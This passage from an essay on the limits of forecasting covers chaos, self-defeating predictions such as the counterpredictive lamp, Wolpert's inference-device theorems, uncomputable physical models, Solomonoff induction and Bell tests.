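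Horizons from different studies are also hard to compare. Gilpin averaged the error over the whole forecast so far, so an accurate beginning can offset a poor end. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) also used 135 chaotic systems but set a tighter error threshold, and its best method stayed within it for only a little over 1 Lyapunov time on average. The threshold alone can hardly explain such a large difference, because the horizon depends only logarithmically on the threshold, as it does on the initial error. The studies also used different methods and training data. To forecast from less data, *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) uses a large language model, which predicts several Lyapunov times ahead from observations that cover only about one.

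### What chaos leaves predictable

A forecaster who can no longer predict a system's exact path may still know a lot about the system. In the example with repeated squaring, the number always stays between −2 and 2, which can be predicted without a precise measurement. Averages are often predictable too. Poincaré explained why with a needle that spins over a dial of a hundred alternating red and black sections. A very slightly harder push moves the stopping point from a red section to the black one beside it. This sensitivity makes a single spin unpredictable, but it also makes the average reliable. If the probability of a push varies smoothly with its strength, the two pushes are almost equally likely, so red and black come up equally often whatever the player's habits are.

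Machine-learning researchers can train models to get these long-run patterns right. *ChaosNexus* (2025) describes a model whose training penalises forecasts that depart from a system's attractor, the set of states the system moves among in the long run. In the paper's examples, the penalty helps long forecasts keep the attractor's shape.

Quantities that change slowly may also remain predictable after the details have become unpredictable. In the 1770s Laplace calculated that the planets' pull on one another causes no steady change in the average size of their orbits. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) studies "quasi-integrals", quantities that stay nearly constant even though the inner planets' motion is chaotic.

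But slow quantities can drift as well. The planes of the planets' orbits turn gradually, and in 1774 Joseph-Louis Lagrange calculated how fast. Laskar gives some of the modern values to fewer digits than Lagrange did, because chaos changes the rates and further digits would be meaningless. Simulations also show that planets could collide or escape within 5 billion years, which would change the solar system's long-run behaviour.

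Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics become unpredictable. A multistable system has several possible long-run patterns, and its starting state determines which one it follows. If a tiny difference in that state can change the pattern, the forecaster can't know which averages to use. In a non-stationary system, the pattern changes unpredictably over time, so past averages may be a poor guide to future ones.

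A model can also fail because conditions have changed since the period it learned from. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested two general forecasting models, Panda and Chronos-2, on a simulated food chain. In safe conditions, Panda's forecasts were accurate for several cycles before they diverged from the simulation, and Chronos-2 did worse. Neither model reliably predicted the food chain's collapse. Someone who knew the equations could have calculated that a collapse was coming, so the failure was due to the models rather than a limit on prediction.

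## The view that no device can predict everything, however powerful

A predictor with exact data, exact laws and unlimited computing power could predict chaotic systems. On the third view, even this predictor must get some questions wrong if it belongs to the world it predicts. The standard example is a lamp wired to do the opposite of whatever a predictor announces. At eleven o'clock the predictor prints "on" or "off" as its forecast of the lamp's state at noon. A sensor on the lamp reads the forecast, and at noon the lamp stays dark if the forecast was "on" and lights if it was "off". Philosophers call such a machine a counterpredictive device, and one would be easy to build.

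Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the problem to an equation. Let A be the lamp's state at noon (1 for lit, 0 for dark) and P the forecast. A correct forecast requires P = A, but the lamp is wired to do the opposite of the forecast, so A = 1 − P. Together these give P = 1 − P, which is impossible if P must be 0 or 1. More knowledge doesn't help. Suppose the predictor has the full wiring diagram and prints 0 whenever it can find no consistent answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the lamp will light. But if the predictor printed 1 to report this, the lamp would stay dark.

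Letting the predictor give probabilities helps very little. A modified lamp could light only when the announced probability of its lighting is below 50%. Announcing exactly 50% leaves the lamp dark and gives a Brier score of 0.25, and any other number scores worse. Even the most powerful predictor would therefore do no better on this lamp than someone who answers 50% to every question.

### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

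The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that even a machine obeying classical physics could not fully predict itself. As Rummens and Cuypers summarise him, he thought a predictor could not describe its own act of describing, or hold enough information about itself. He also used the incompleteness results of the logician Kurt Gödel, which show that a consistent formal system containing arithmetic cannot settle every question it can express. Popper suggested that a computer could not foresee whether it would later be able to answer such a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer could make the machine's response easy to predict by having it print an error message whenever it meets a mathematical question.

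Donald MacKay applied the argument to human decisions in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose a scientist calculates from the state of a woman's brain that she will order tea. If she hears the forecast and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist used. MacKay counted a forecast as true only if it would hold whether or not she learned of it and believed it. By that standard no forecast of a human action is true in advance, and he concluded that a choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. The standard is too strict because it requires an action not to depend on earlier events that help to cause it. If the scientist seals the forecast in an envelope, it can still be true in the ordinary sense.

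In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven gave a version of the argument in which the predictor does not announce its forecast. The person has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, so they can work out the forecast themselves and then do the opposite. Scriven inferred that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, though he acknowledged that arguments that something is impossible have a poor record.

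In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's result depends on how much each side can calculate. The predictor must work through the person's reasoning, while the person works through the predictor's. Scriven assumed that both could finish, but they can't, because each needs to calculate more than the other.

Rummens and Cuypers accept that speed matters if the predictor and its opponent can both keep calculating until the last moment. If both have finite speed, the faster one wins, so a designer can always defeat a given predictor by building a faster opponent. An infinitely fast predictor would beat any finite opponent, but only by waiting until the opponent had no time left to react, which hardly counts as prediction. They therefore require the predictor to announce its forecast by a fixed time. The lamp then wins however fast the predictor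 is, because it reads the forecast and has nothing to calculate.

More computing power doesn't help in predicting the lamp, but it decides the outcome in Scriven's version. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) makes the second point with two agents, Alice and Bob. Arguments from self-reference don't rule out Alice predicting Bob, as long as she has slightly more computing power than he does. In complexity theory, for example, a single program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. If a superintelligence kept its forecasts secret, a person would have little chance of defeating them by trying to reproduce its calculations.

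### Wolpert's inference devices

These examples don't rule out a better-designed device that could predict everything. David Wolpert, then at NASA, proved in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that no such device is possible. The paper starts with the set U of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Each history u covers all of space and time. A quantity Γ, such as the state of the sky over Greenwich at noon, has a definite value Γ(u) in each history.

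A predictor is part of the universe, so the history also fixes everything about it. Wolpert describes it by two functions, X and Y. The setup X(u) covers the question that its operator asks, the data and the program. The conclusion Y(u) is the answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. He calls the pair (X, Y) an inference device. It infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Γ equal γ?" In symbols, every history u must satisfy

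$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(Y(u) = 1 \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma\bigr)$$

A universe with only three possible histories is enough to illustrate this. The example below takes its numbers from *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* and adds the weather.

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Sky at noon Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| b | 2 | no | cloudy |
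| c | 1 | no | clear |

The operator chooses setup 1 to ask whether the sky will be cloudy. The history must then be a or c, and the device's answer is right in both. The operator chooses setup 2 to ask whether the sky will be clear. The history must then be b, and the answer "no" is right. The device therefore infers the state of the sky. This standard is generous because an answer counts even when it is right by accident, which makes a proof that every device must sometimes fail it stronger.

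For the proof, let Γ be the device's own answer Y, and suppose the device is asked, "Will your answer be no?" To be right, it would need a setup in which Y is 1 (yes) exactly when Y is −1 (no), which is impossible. So for every device there is at least one quantity it cannot infer.

The question that the device gets wrong doesn't have to mention the device. Let G be the set of all states of the universe at eleven o'clock in which the device is displaying "yes". In a deterministic universe, each of these states leads to a definite state at noon. Let H be the set of those noon states. The question is whether the universe at noon will lie outside H. If the device displays "yes", the universe is in G at eleven and so in H at noon, which makes the answer wrong. If it displays "no", the universe is outside G at eleven and, provided that different states never lead to the same state, outside H at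 noon, so that answer is wrong too. Wolpert points out that the device would fail even if its program contained the correct answer. The lamp is a simple way to show whether the universe is in H.

Another device might be able to answer the question that this one can't. But a team of predictors, with a supervisor to choose which of them should answer, is itself a single device, so there is some other question that the whole team can't answer.

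Wolpert showed that two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other's answer. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. The result doesn't depend on a specially constructed question. If each device could infer the other's answer, Alice's device would have a setup that makes its answer match Bob's, and Bob's would have a setup that makes its answer the opposite of Alice's. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together, and the two answers would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. One of the devices may still infer the other. In any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

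These proofs don't depend on how a device gets from its setup to its answer, so Wolpert states that the limits hold even in a finite universe, even without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even for devices more powerful than a Turing machine. They would apply to a hypercomputer too, because its halting oracle would be part of the device and its display would still show either "yes" or "no".

Other proofs in this field do depend on computing power. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) covers any deterministic program with a known limit on its running time. It shows how to construct an experiment that runs the program on a description of the experiment itself, then records the opposite of the forecast's first digit as its own first digit. A standard theorem of computability by Stephen Kleene guarantees that the experiment can use its own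 description in this way. But the experiment must be able to run the predictor, so the proof does not cover a predictor too large to fit inside the experiment or a hypercomputer that no program can imitate.

### Whether this refutes Laplace

Wolpert claims only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". He argues that even a fully deterministic universe could not contain a mind that reliably predicted everything in it.

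Rummens and Cuypers base their analysis on the difference between a demon inside the universe and one outside it. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes both the printed forecast P and the lamp's state A. A demon outside the universe makes its own forecast, P\*, which no lamp can read, and it can always make P\* equal A. An embedded predictor, meaning one inside the universe, needs P to equal A, but the initial state has already fixed both, so whether they are equal depends on the laws and the circumstances. Determinism therefore guarantees that an external demon can succeed, but not that an embedded predictor can.

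Embedded predictors often succeed because their forecasts barely affect what they predict. An astronomer's calculations have a gravitational effect on Jupiter, but it is far too small to matter. When a forecast does affect the outcome, the outcome is some function f of the forecast, and the predictor needs a forecast P for which P = f(P). Rummens and Cuypers think that such equations generally have no solution, which seems too pessimistic. A lamp that responds to forecasts can either copy them or reverse them, and only reversing them makes a correct forecast impossible. With three outcomes, there are 27 ways in which the outcome could depend on the forecast, and only eight of them rule out a correct one. The share that rules one out approaches about 37% as the number of outcomes grows. Real cases aren't drawn at random from these possibilities, but the count gives no reason to treat the lamp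 that reverses forecasts as typical, and some public forecasts help bring about what they predict.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if someone connected an embedded demon to the lamp. It seems that the demon must be right, but also that the lamp must do the opposite of what it predicts. She compares this to time-travel puzzles, because a demon that knew enough to determine the future would be passing information about that future to a machine built to prevent it. She concludes that determinism doesn't imply that such a demon could exist.

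In Newton's physics, a list of past events settles what happens next only if it is complete, because a body missing from the list could always exert a force. Ismael argues that an embedded observer can collect facts forever without learning that there are no more to collect. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so a predictor at eleven can have no information about radiation from a distant star that will reach the lamp at half past eleven. What happens at noon therefore depends partly on events the predictor could not have known about when it made its forecast.

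Critics think this explanation is either insufficient or unnecessary. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't have to know that its list is complete. In a Newtonian universe, it could guess correctly that it is. It would then have all the correct information, and the lamp would still prove its prediction wrong. He also imagines a universe that is a finite grid of cells with clearly marked edges, where an explorer could visit every cell. Imprecise measurement doesn't explain the failure either, because ordinary instruments are more than precise enough to predict a sturdy lamp that responds within seconds.

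Dorst's own explanation relies on what philosophers call the Humean view, that laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens rather than control events. The history of the universe includes the predictor's failure, so no correct summary could have led the predictor to that false forecast. Dorst admits that his explanation works only if the future doesn't yet exist, which is a lot to assume in order to explain a failed prediction about a lamp.

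Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that the puzzle needs no such explanation and that we need not deny that an embedded demon is possible. They say it is incoherent for a perfect demon to meet a perfect lamp, just as it is incoherent to say, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast, and because you hear this you will not." Syrakos, in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, likewise takes the puzzle to show only that nobody can predict something while acting to falsify the prediction.

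This simpler reading is enough for understanding the limits of forecasting. The philosophers agree that an embedded demon would fail to predict the lamp, but disagree about why it must fail. Their dispute doesn't affect forecasts that the lamp cannot read.

### How much the theorems rule out

Wolpert's theorems rule out a predictor that is right about everything, but they don't establish how often a good predictor must be wrong. They would hold even if it failed on only one question among billions. The same mathematics applies to observation and memory, so it also proves that no recording device can infallibly answer every question about the past, yet recording devices are still useful. Wolpert writes that the limits are often "not relevant", because people usually want answers about a particular set of quantities. He proves that, under mild conditions, some possible device could infer every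 quantity in such a set, though he doesn't show that anyone could build it.

The result about pairs sets almost no limit when inferences need only be probably correct. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* describes two distinguishable devices that infer each other with nearly perfect accuracy. The contradiction arises only when one device is set to match the other while the other is set to differ. For the devices to be distinguishable, this combination must be possible, but it may be extremely rare.

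A stronger limit applies if the devices' setups are statistically independent. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than tossing a coin. If each device has two equally likely setups, the product of their accuracies is at most ¼. For example, both can score ½, which means each is right 75% of the time on average. This bound applies only to two machines trying to predict each other's answers under particular assumptions, and it would matter most to closely matched rivals.

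The theorems set no comparable bound on predicting storms, prices or most human behaviour. Storms do not react to forecasts, although heat from a weather centre's computers does disturb the air slightly. Chaos will amplify that disturbance, but it will also amplify countless other small ones that instruments miss, so measurement is the more serious problem for weather forecasts. Ismael considers the effect of predictions negligible for the tides in New Zealand but very disruptive in social life, where people often act on what they think others expect of them. Published election forecasts can change who votes, and traders use one another's predictions to decide what to buy. How much such reactions reduce accuracy depends on their strength, which the theorems do not specify.

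Keeping a forecast private avoids the simplest cases. If the predictor hides its slip and somebody else feeds the lamp a guess, the predictor can forecast the lamp by first predicting that guess. But a predictor that acts on its forecast may reveal it. For example, other traders can infer something about what a buyer expects from a large purchase of shares.

A predictor that must announce its forecast can still state truthfully that the lamp will light if it announces "off" and stay dark if it announces "on". It fails only when it must give the lamp a single forecast. It also controls the lamp, because it can produce either state by announcing the opposite. Ismael describes a related advantage for an oracle whose answer makes itself true, since the oracle can choose the answer with the consequences it likes best.

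## Whether a hypercomputer would forecast better

A hypercomputer would fail to predict the lamp, like any other predictor, because Wolpert's theorems cover it too. But if some natural processes are uncomputable, a machine with a halting oracle could predict events that no ordinary computer could, however fast. Physicists and mathematicians have described many such processes in theoretical models, though each relies on an idealisation, such as exact positions or endless time.

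### Uncomputable behaviour in models of physics

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single particle moving through a three-dimensional landscape of forces can simulate a Turing machine. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares his design to a customisable pinball machine with one moving part. Such designs store the machine's tape in the particle's position, which has infinitely many digits, so each digit can represent one symbol. The forces steer the particle so that the digits change according to the machine's rules. The particle enters a certain region if and only if the machine halts. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will halt, which is known as the halting problem, so no program can always predict whether the particle will reach that region. Moore points out that this holds even when the starting position is known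 exactly, which makes it a stronger kind of unpredictability than chaos.

*Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) shows that a single ball bouncing on a flat table with fixed walls can simulate any Turing machine. If the machine stops, the ball hits the last wall head-on and retraces its path. Otherwise its path never repeats. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether the path repeats. Miranda and Ramos consider undecidability, like chaos, a fundamental obstacle to long-term prediction.

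But their walls would be impossible to build. To read a symbol k cells from the start of the tape, a wall needs 2²ᵏ⁺¹ straight segments, each 3⁻⁽³ᵏ⁺²⁾ times as wide as the strip that stores the tape. If the strip is a metre wide, reading the seventh cell takes more than 32,000 segments, each about a tenth of the width of an atom. A real table could run only programs that use about a dozen cells of memory.

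The design also needs endless time, because the question is whether a path will ever repeat. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* calls this kind of uncomputability routine, because the state at any given time is still a computable function of the starting data. An ordinary computer can calculate where the ball will be after a thousand bounces by following it with enough digits, and most forecasts are also for a specific time.

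Pour-El and Richards (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data such that its unique solution is not computable*, found an example that does have a date. A computer can calculate the height of their three-dimensional wave at time 0 to any accuracy, but not its height at time 1. For a wave that starts at rest and travels at speed 1, the height at a point x after time t is

$$u(x,t) = A(t) + t\,A'(t)$$

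where A(t) is the average starting height over a sphere of radius t around x, and A′(t) is the rate at which that average changes with the radius. A function can be computable even though its slope is not. Very low ripples barely change the height of a wave, but they can be as steep as large waves if they are narrow enough, so the example needs infinitely many ever finer ripples.

In *non-computable waves*, Weihrauch (2000) asked whether this theorem could lead to a "wave computer" that beats the Turing machine. The formula suggests that it could not, because the computer's builder would have to shape arbitrarily fine ripples, which no material made of molecules can carry. If the starting data also give the starting wave's slopes to any desired accuracy, an ordinary computer can calculate the later wave.

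Another famous result depends on infinite size. The spectral gap of a material is the difference in energy between its lowest state and the next one up. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that no algorithm can determine, for every set of interactions between quantum particles on a grid, whether the gap stays above some fixed value as the grid grows without limit. They did this by designing interactions for which the answer depends on whether a Turing machine stops. Real samples are finite, so physicists can measure or simulate them, as Nature's *Paradox at the heart of mathematics makes physics problem unanswerable* (2015) explains. The theorem still matters when extrapolating from small samples, because the gap could appear or vanish when a sample grows by a single atom.

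A small change in energy can undo a version of this result for a one-dimensional chain of particles. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, explain that markers divide the chain into segments. Each segment has an energy just below −½, which almost exactly cancels a penalty of ½ for its marker. The proof relies on the tiny remainder, which in the simplest version is at most 2⁻ʷ for a segment of w particles. An extra energy of one millionth per marker outweighs that remainder in every segment of 20 or more particles. Computations that need segments this long then stop affecting the gap, and an ordinary computer can settle the question by checking chains up to a fixed length. Nobody knows whether such a small change could also undo the two-dimensional result.

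Fluids can compute too. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) described a steady, frictionless flow in which no algorithm can always tell whether a drifting particle will reach a given region. But their fluid fills a curved three-dimensional sphere, and Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2024) acknowledge in *Towards a Fluid computer* that a version in ordinary flat space needs infinite energy. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) allowed any amount of viscosity but had to deform the space containing the fluid, generally by more than a small amount.

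In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers that construct such flows in ordinary space, using a specially designed force to push a viscous fluid. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie 2026) describes a version in which the force fades away and the flow encodes each stage of the computation at a smaller scale. The computation requires exact positions, with "no finite-precision tolerance".

Braunstein (2026), in *Physical completion of the Navier-Stokes equations*, points out that the standard equations for viscous fluids assume zero temperature and infinitely fine detail, whereas real fluids have thermal noise and consist of molecules. The same assumptions underlie the question of whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations break down after a finite time. The mathematician Terence Tao had proposed tackling this question by building a computer out of fluid. *Notes on Generative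 AI for Mathematical Research (2026)* lists two recent proofs that blow-up can happen, one by OpenAI for fluids pushed by a force and one by Levent Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, for fluids left alone. After a blow-up, the equations would no longer be useful, but a real fluid would keep moving, and a forecaster would need a model that included its molecules.

### What noise does to uncomputability

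Even a very simple formula can behave uncomputably, but sometimes only when a number in it is set to an exact value. Rojas and Yampolsky (2026), in *The computational capacity of the Logistic family*, studied the rule that replaces x with ax(1 − x), where a is a fixed number between 0 and 4. Starting from ½, they recorded at each step whether the result was below ½. For some values of a, deciding which patterns ever appear in this record is as hard as the halting problem. But a randomly chosen a has zero probability of being one of these values, and for almost every a, an algorithm that can read its digits answers the question quickly. The rule is chaotic at all of the exceptional values.

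Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, studied systems that follow a rule at each step and then jump a small random distance. Without noise, the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, but in what they call "Turing chaos" even those are uncomputable. They proved that if each jump is equally likely to land anywhere within a distance ε, then for almost every ε an ordinary computer can calculate the long-run statistics to any accuracy. If the noise follows a bell curve and the rule is mathematically convenient, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of digits required. Noise can therefore make a system's long-run average easier to predict while making its state next week harder to predict.

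An informal explanation is that noise limits memory. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is about a millionth, only about a million values are reliably distinguishable, or 20 bits of memory. A deterministic machine with 20 bits of memory must stop or return to an earlier state within about a million steps, so running it for that long shows whether it stops. The halting problem is unsolvable only because Turing machines have unlimited memory. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure (2015)* proves the related result that the memory needed to calculate the statistics grows only polynomially with the logarithm of 1/ε.

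But computable problems can still require a great deal of computation. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, considers whether a system that starts at one point will ever reach another. No algorithm can answer this for all systems, but one can for robust systems, where sufficiently small disturbances do not change which points are reachable. If the size of the disturbances a system tolerates does not shrink too fast as the problem grows, the calculation needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Blanc proves that some of these problems are as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, and the best known general methods for such problems take exponential time.

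Braverman and colleagues conjecture that noise removes uncomputability from every system described by a fixed, finite set of quantities. They say a computer with unlimited storage, which can resist noise, could still be uncomputable. Douglas and Mghirbi (2026), in *Undecidable quantum storage*, have since designed noisy quantum memories whose behaviour remains undecidable. The noise rate determines which program the memory runs, and the memory erases its contents if the program stops. No algorithm can determine for every noise rate whether larger and larger versions of the memory would keep their contents for longer and longer. This result doesn't contradict the conjecture, because it concerns memories that grow without limit. The noise rates are also astronomically small. Predicting one memory of known size over a fixed period is a finite calculation.

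Wolpert told Quanta Magazine that undecidable physical systems "place major limitations on what we humans can come up with". Undecidability does rule out a general method for predicting every system for all time. But forecasters usually ask what a finite, noisy system will do by a given date, and a halting oracle would help little with that. The uncomputable examples compute in digits far too fine to measure, so measurement error would ruin a forecast made with ordinary instruments long before uncomputability mattered.

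### The ideal learner

A halting oracle would also make possible an ideal way of learning from data. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, proposed it in the early 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The total weight of a string x, and the forecast that the next bit will be 1, are

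$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output starts with } x} 2^{-|p|}, \qquad P(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

where |p| is the length of program p, and x1 is the string x followed by a 1. Short explanations therefore count for more, but no computable explanation is ruled out in advance.

An ordinary computer can't calculate M exactly. As it runs more programs for longer, its estimate of M rises towards the true value, but some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, so it can't determine how far the estimate still has to rise. A halting oracle could, because it can determine whether a search will ever stop, including a search that stops only when the estimate passes 0.3, for example.

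Solomonoff published a bound on the method's errors in 1978. Suppose a computable law μ gives the true probabilities, and the shortest program for that law has K bits. The law is then one of the explanations in the mixture, so M(x) is at least 2⁻ᴷμ(x) for any data x. It follows that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is never more than K ln 2. The average of this logarithm equals the sum, over all forecasts, of the divergence between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. By a standard inequality, the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1 is at most half the divergence, so

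$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(m_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \;\leq\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

where mₜ and μₜ are the predicted and true probabilities that bit t is a 1. The exact value of K depends on the programming language, which adds a constant. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I (2015)* includes the factor of one half, while *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction (2011)* gives twice this bound because it adds the errors for both possible values of each bit.

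If the shortest program for the true law has 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, no matter how many forecasts the predictor makes. On average, at most about 34,700 of those forecasts can miss the true probability by ten percentage points or more.

When the law fixes every bit, outright mistakes are similarly bounded. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state that the total probability the predictor assigns to wrong bits is at most K ln 2 plus a constant, or about 693 when K is 1,000 bits. Someone who always bet on the likelier bit would lose at most about 1,386 bets, because the wrong bit must have had a probability of at least one half each time they lost. The predictor can also learn a pattern in otherwise unpredictable data. If every second bit copies the one before, the predictor eventually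 predicts the copies almost perfectly, even if the other bits are random.

For a fair coin, the true probability is 50% on every toss. A very short program can express this law, so the predictor's forecasts soon get close to 50%, and it then scores no better than anyone else who answers 50%. The bound limits how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities, but those probabilities may be uninformative. Solomonoff induction gradually removes one part of the forecaster's error described earlier, the divergence, but leaves the other part, the irreducible error.

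The same thing can happen when the law is deterministic, as with Lorenz's doubling rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If the starting number is random and an instrument shows only whether each number is below or above ½, its readings are statistically identical to tosses of a fair coin. Each reading reveals a little more about the starting number that nobody could have known before. A hypercomputer with the exact rule would still have to give each side of ½ a 50% chance in every forecast.

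Ordinary computers can come close to Solomonoff induction. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability (2011)* describes it as computable only in the limit, so more computing brings the forecasts ever closer to the ideal. A simpler approach is to consider only programs that produce each bit within a generous time limit. The same proof then works for any law with a program fast enough to meet the limit. A halting oracle would help only if the true law had no program fast enough to meet any limit the forecaster had tried.

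The bound also assumes that the true law is computable. It may not be if people react to a hypercomputer's forecasts, because events would then depend on a machine that no ordinary computer can simulate.

### Computable but expensive

For most forecasts, the amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle than uncomputability. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in *Origins of Randomness in Physical Systems* (1985) that many systems behave in such complicated ways that they look random in every practical experiment, even without outside noise. He suggested that fluid turbulence arises this way. He calls a system "computationally irreducible" if no method of predicting its behavior takes much less work than following it step by step. A planet circling a single star is reducible, because a formula gives its position in a thousand years without the need to calculate its positions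 in between.

Wolfram's best-known illustration is rule 30, which recolours a row of black and white cells at each step. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it copies its left-hand neighbour. If the row starts with a single black cell, that cell goes through a sequence of colours that looks random. Running a million steps takes about a trillion cell updates, which is easy for a modern computer.

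Irreducibility limits forecasters who can't calculate faster than events unfold. It wouldn't stop a superintelligence with unlimited computing power, which wouldn't need a halting oracle to overcome it. Forecasters may also need only the large-scale behaviour, which can have a shortcut even when the details don't. For example, the average properties of a gas can be calculated without tracking each molecule.

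Unlimited ordinary computing would allow simulations as detailed as the data justified. Measurement error would then be the main limit on forecasts of chaotic systems.

A hypercomputer would also make full Bayesian inference possible. A forecaster would start with a probability for every model under consideration, multiply each by the probability of the observed data under that model, and average the models' forecasts, weighted by the results. Today this often requires too much computation. If each of 100 factors might or might not matter, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to compare. Statisticians therefore use approximations that may miss good models or make forecasts overconfident.

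A third use would be reconstructing the past. A computer could run every possible earlier state forward and keep the ones that matched all surviving records, including photographs, instrument readings and letters. This might reveal a great deal about the past, but not necessarily about the future. With Lorenz's rule, 20 reports of "below ½" or "above ½" fix the starting number to about one part in a million. But they fix the latest number no more precisely than the last report alone does, because each doubling also doubles the uncertainty.

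### Randomness that depends on the observer

Pseudorandom numbers are unpredictable only when computing power is limited. With enough of it, a forecaster could work out a secure generator's secret seed from the first few hundred bits of output. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a computer that tested a billion billion a second would need around 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

Ordinary encryption would fail in the same way. A hypercomputer could try every key, and for a message of more than a few hundred letters, almost certainly only one key would produce readable text. People encrypt their plans, orders and accounts, so decryption would in effect provide new data, which could improve forecasts of human affairs far more than a finer simulation would.

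Some codes would remain secure even against a hypercomputer. A one-time pad uses a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Every possible message of that length corresponds to some key, so trying all the keys would reveal only the message's length.

A hypercomputer could also predict the binary digits of numbers such as Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit will eventually stop. These digits are as unpredictable as coin tosses to any ordinary computer, however powerful. A computer with a halting oracle could calculate as many of them as anyone wanted. But no known physical process produces these digits, so calculating them would not help with forecasts of the world.

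The table compares what each resource would add for a range of tasks. "Unlimited computing" means an ordinary computer with as much speed and memory as it needs, and the last column gives the further benefit of a halting oracle.

| Task | Better data | Unlimited computing | Halting oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss, forecast from past tosses | A great deal, if someone measures the launch | Nothing | Nothing |
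| The weather some days ahead | More lead time, with diminishing returns | Finer simulation and a better estimate of the present state | Nothing known |
| Long-run averages of a noisy system with a known, computable law | Little | As much accuracy as anyone wants | Nothing |
| An election next year | Probably a good deal | Better use of the same evidence | Nothing known |
| The next output of a secure pseudorandom generator | Everything, if the data include the seed | Everything, after a few hundred bits of output | Nothing |
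| The contents of a message encrypted with a one-time pad | Everything, if the data include the key | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whether a known program will stop within a million steps | Nothing | Everything | Nothing |
| Whether a known program will ever stop | Nothing | An answer for many programs, but not all | Everything |
| A lamp wired to do the opposite of the forecast | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

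## Whether better instruments could extend forecasts without end

According to the horizon formula for chaos, a forecaster could predict as far ahead as it liked if its instruments kept reducing the initial error δ₀. But physics may limit how small δ₀ can get, or small errors may grow so much faster than large ones that removing them barely extends the forecast.

### Whether quantum events have hidden causes

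Quantum theory is the usual reason to expect that better instruments could not extend forecasts without end. For many events, such as which of two detectors a photon will reach, it gives only probabilities. Albert Einstein suspected that the theory left out details that would determine each outcome. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test one version of this idea.

A source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. Each laboratory chooses between two measurements, numbered 0 and 1, and gets a result of +1 or −1. Suppose each particle leaves the source with a definite answer ready for either measurement, a₀ and a₁ for one particle and b₀ and b₁ for the other. Then

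$$S = a_0b_0 + a_0b_1 + a_1b_0 - a_1b_1 = a_0(b_0+b_1) + a_1(b_0-b_1)$$

One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so neither S nor its average over many pairs can exceed 2. For some entangled particles, which share a single quantum state, quantum theory predicts an average of 2√2, or about 2.83. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) reviews the experiments, which have exceeded the limit of 2 with all the major loopholes closed.

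These experiments rule out every theory in which a result depends only on the local measurement and on what the particles carry from their source, even if chance also plays a part. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the choice of measurement is independent of what the particles carry. The experiments don't rule out determinism, because a deterministic theory can still match the results if measuring one particle instantly affects the other.

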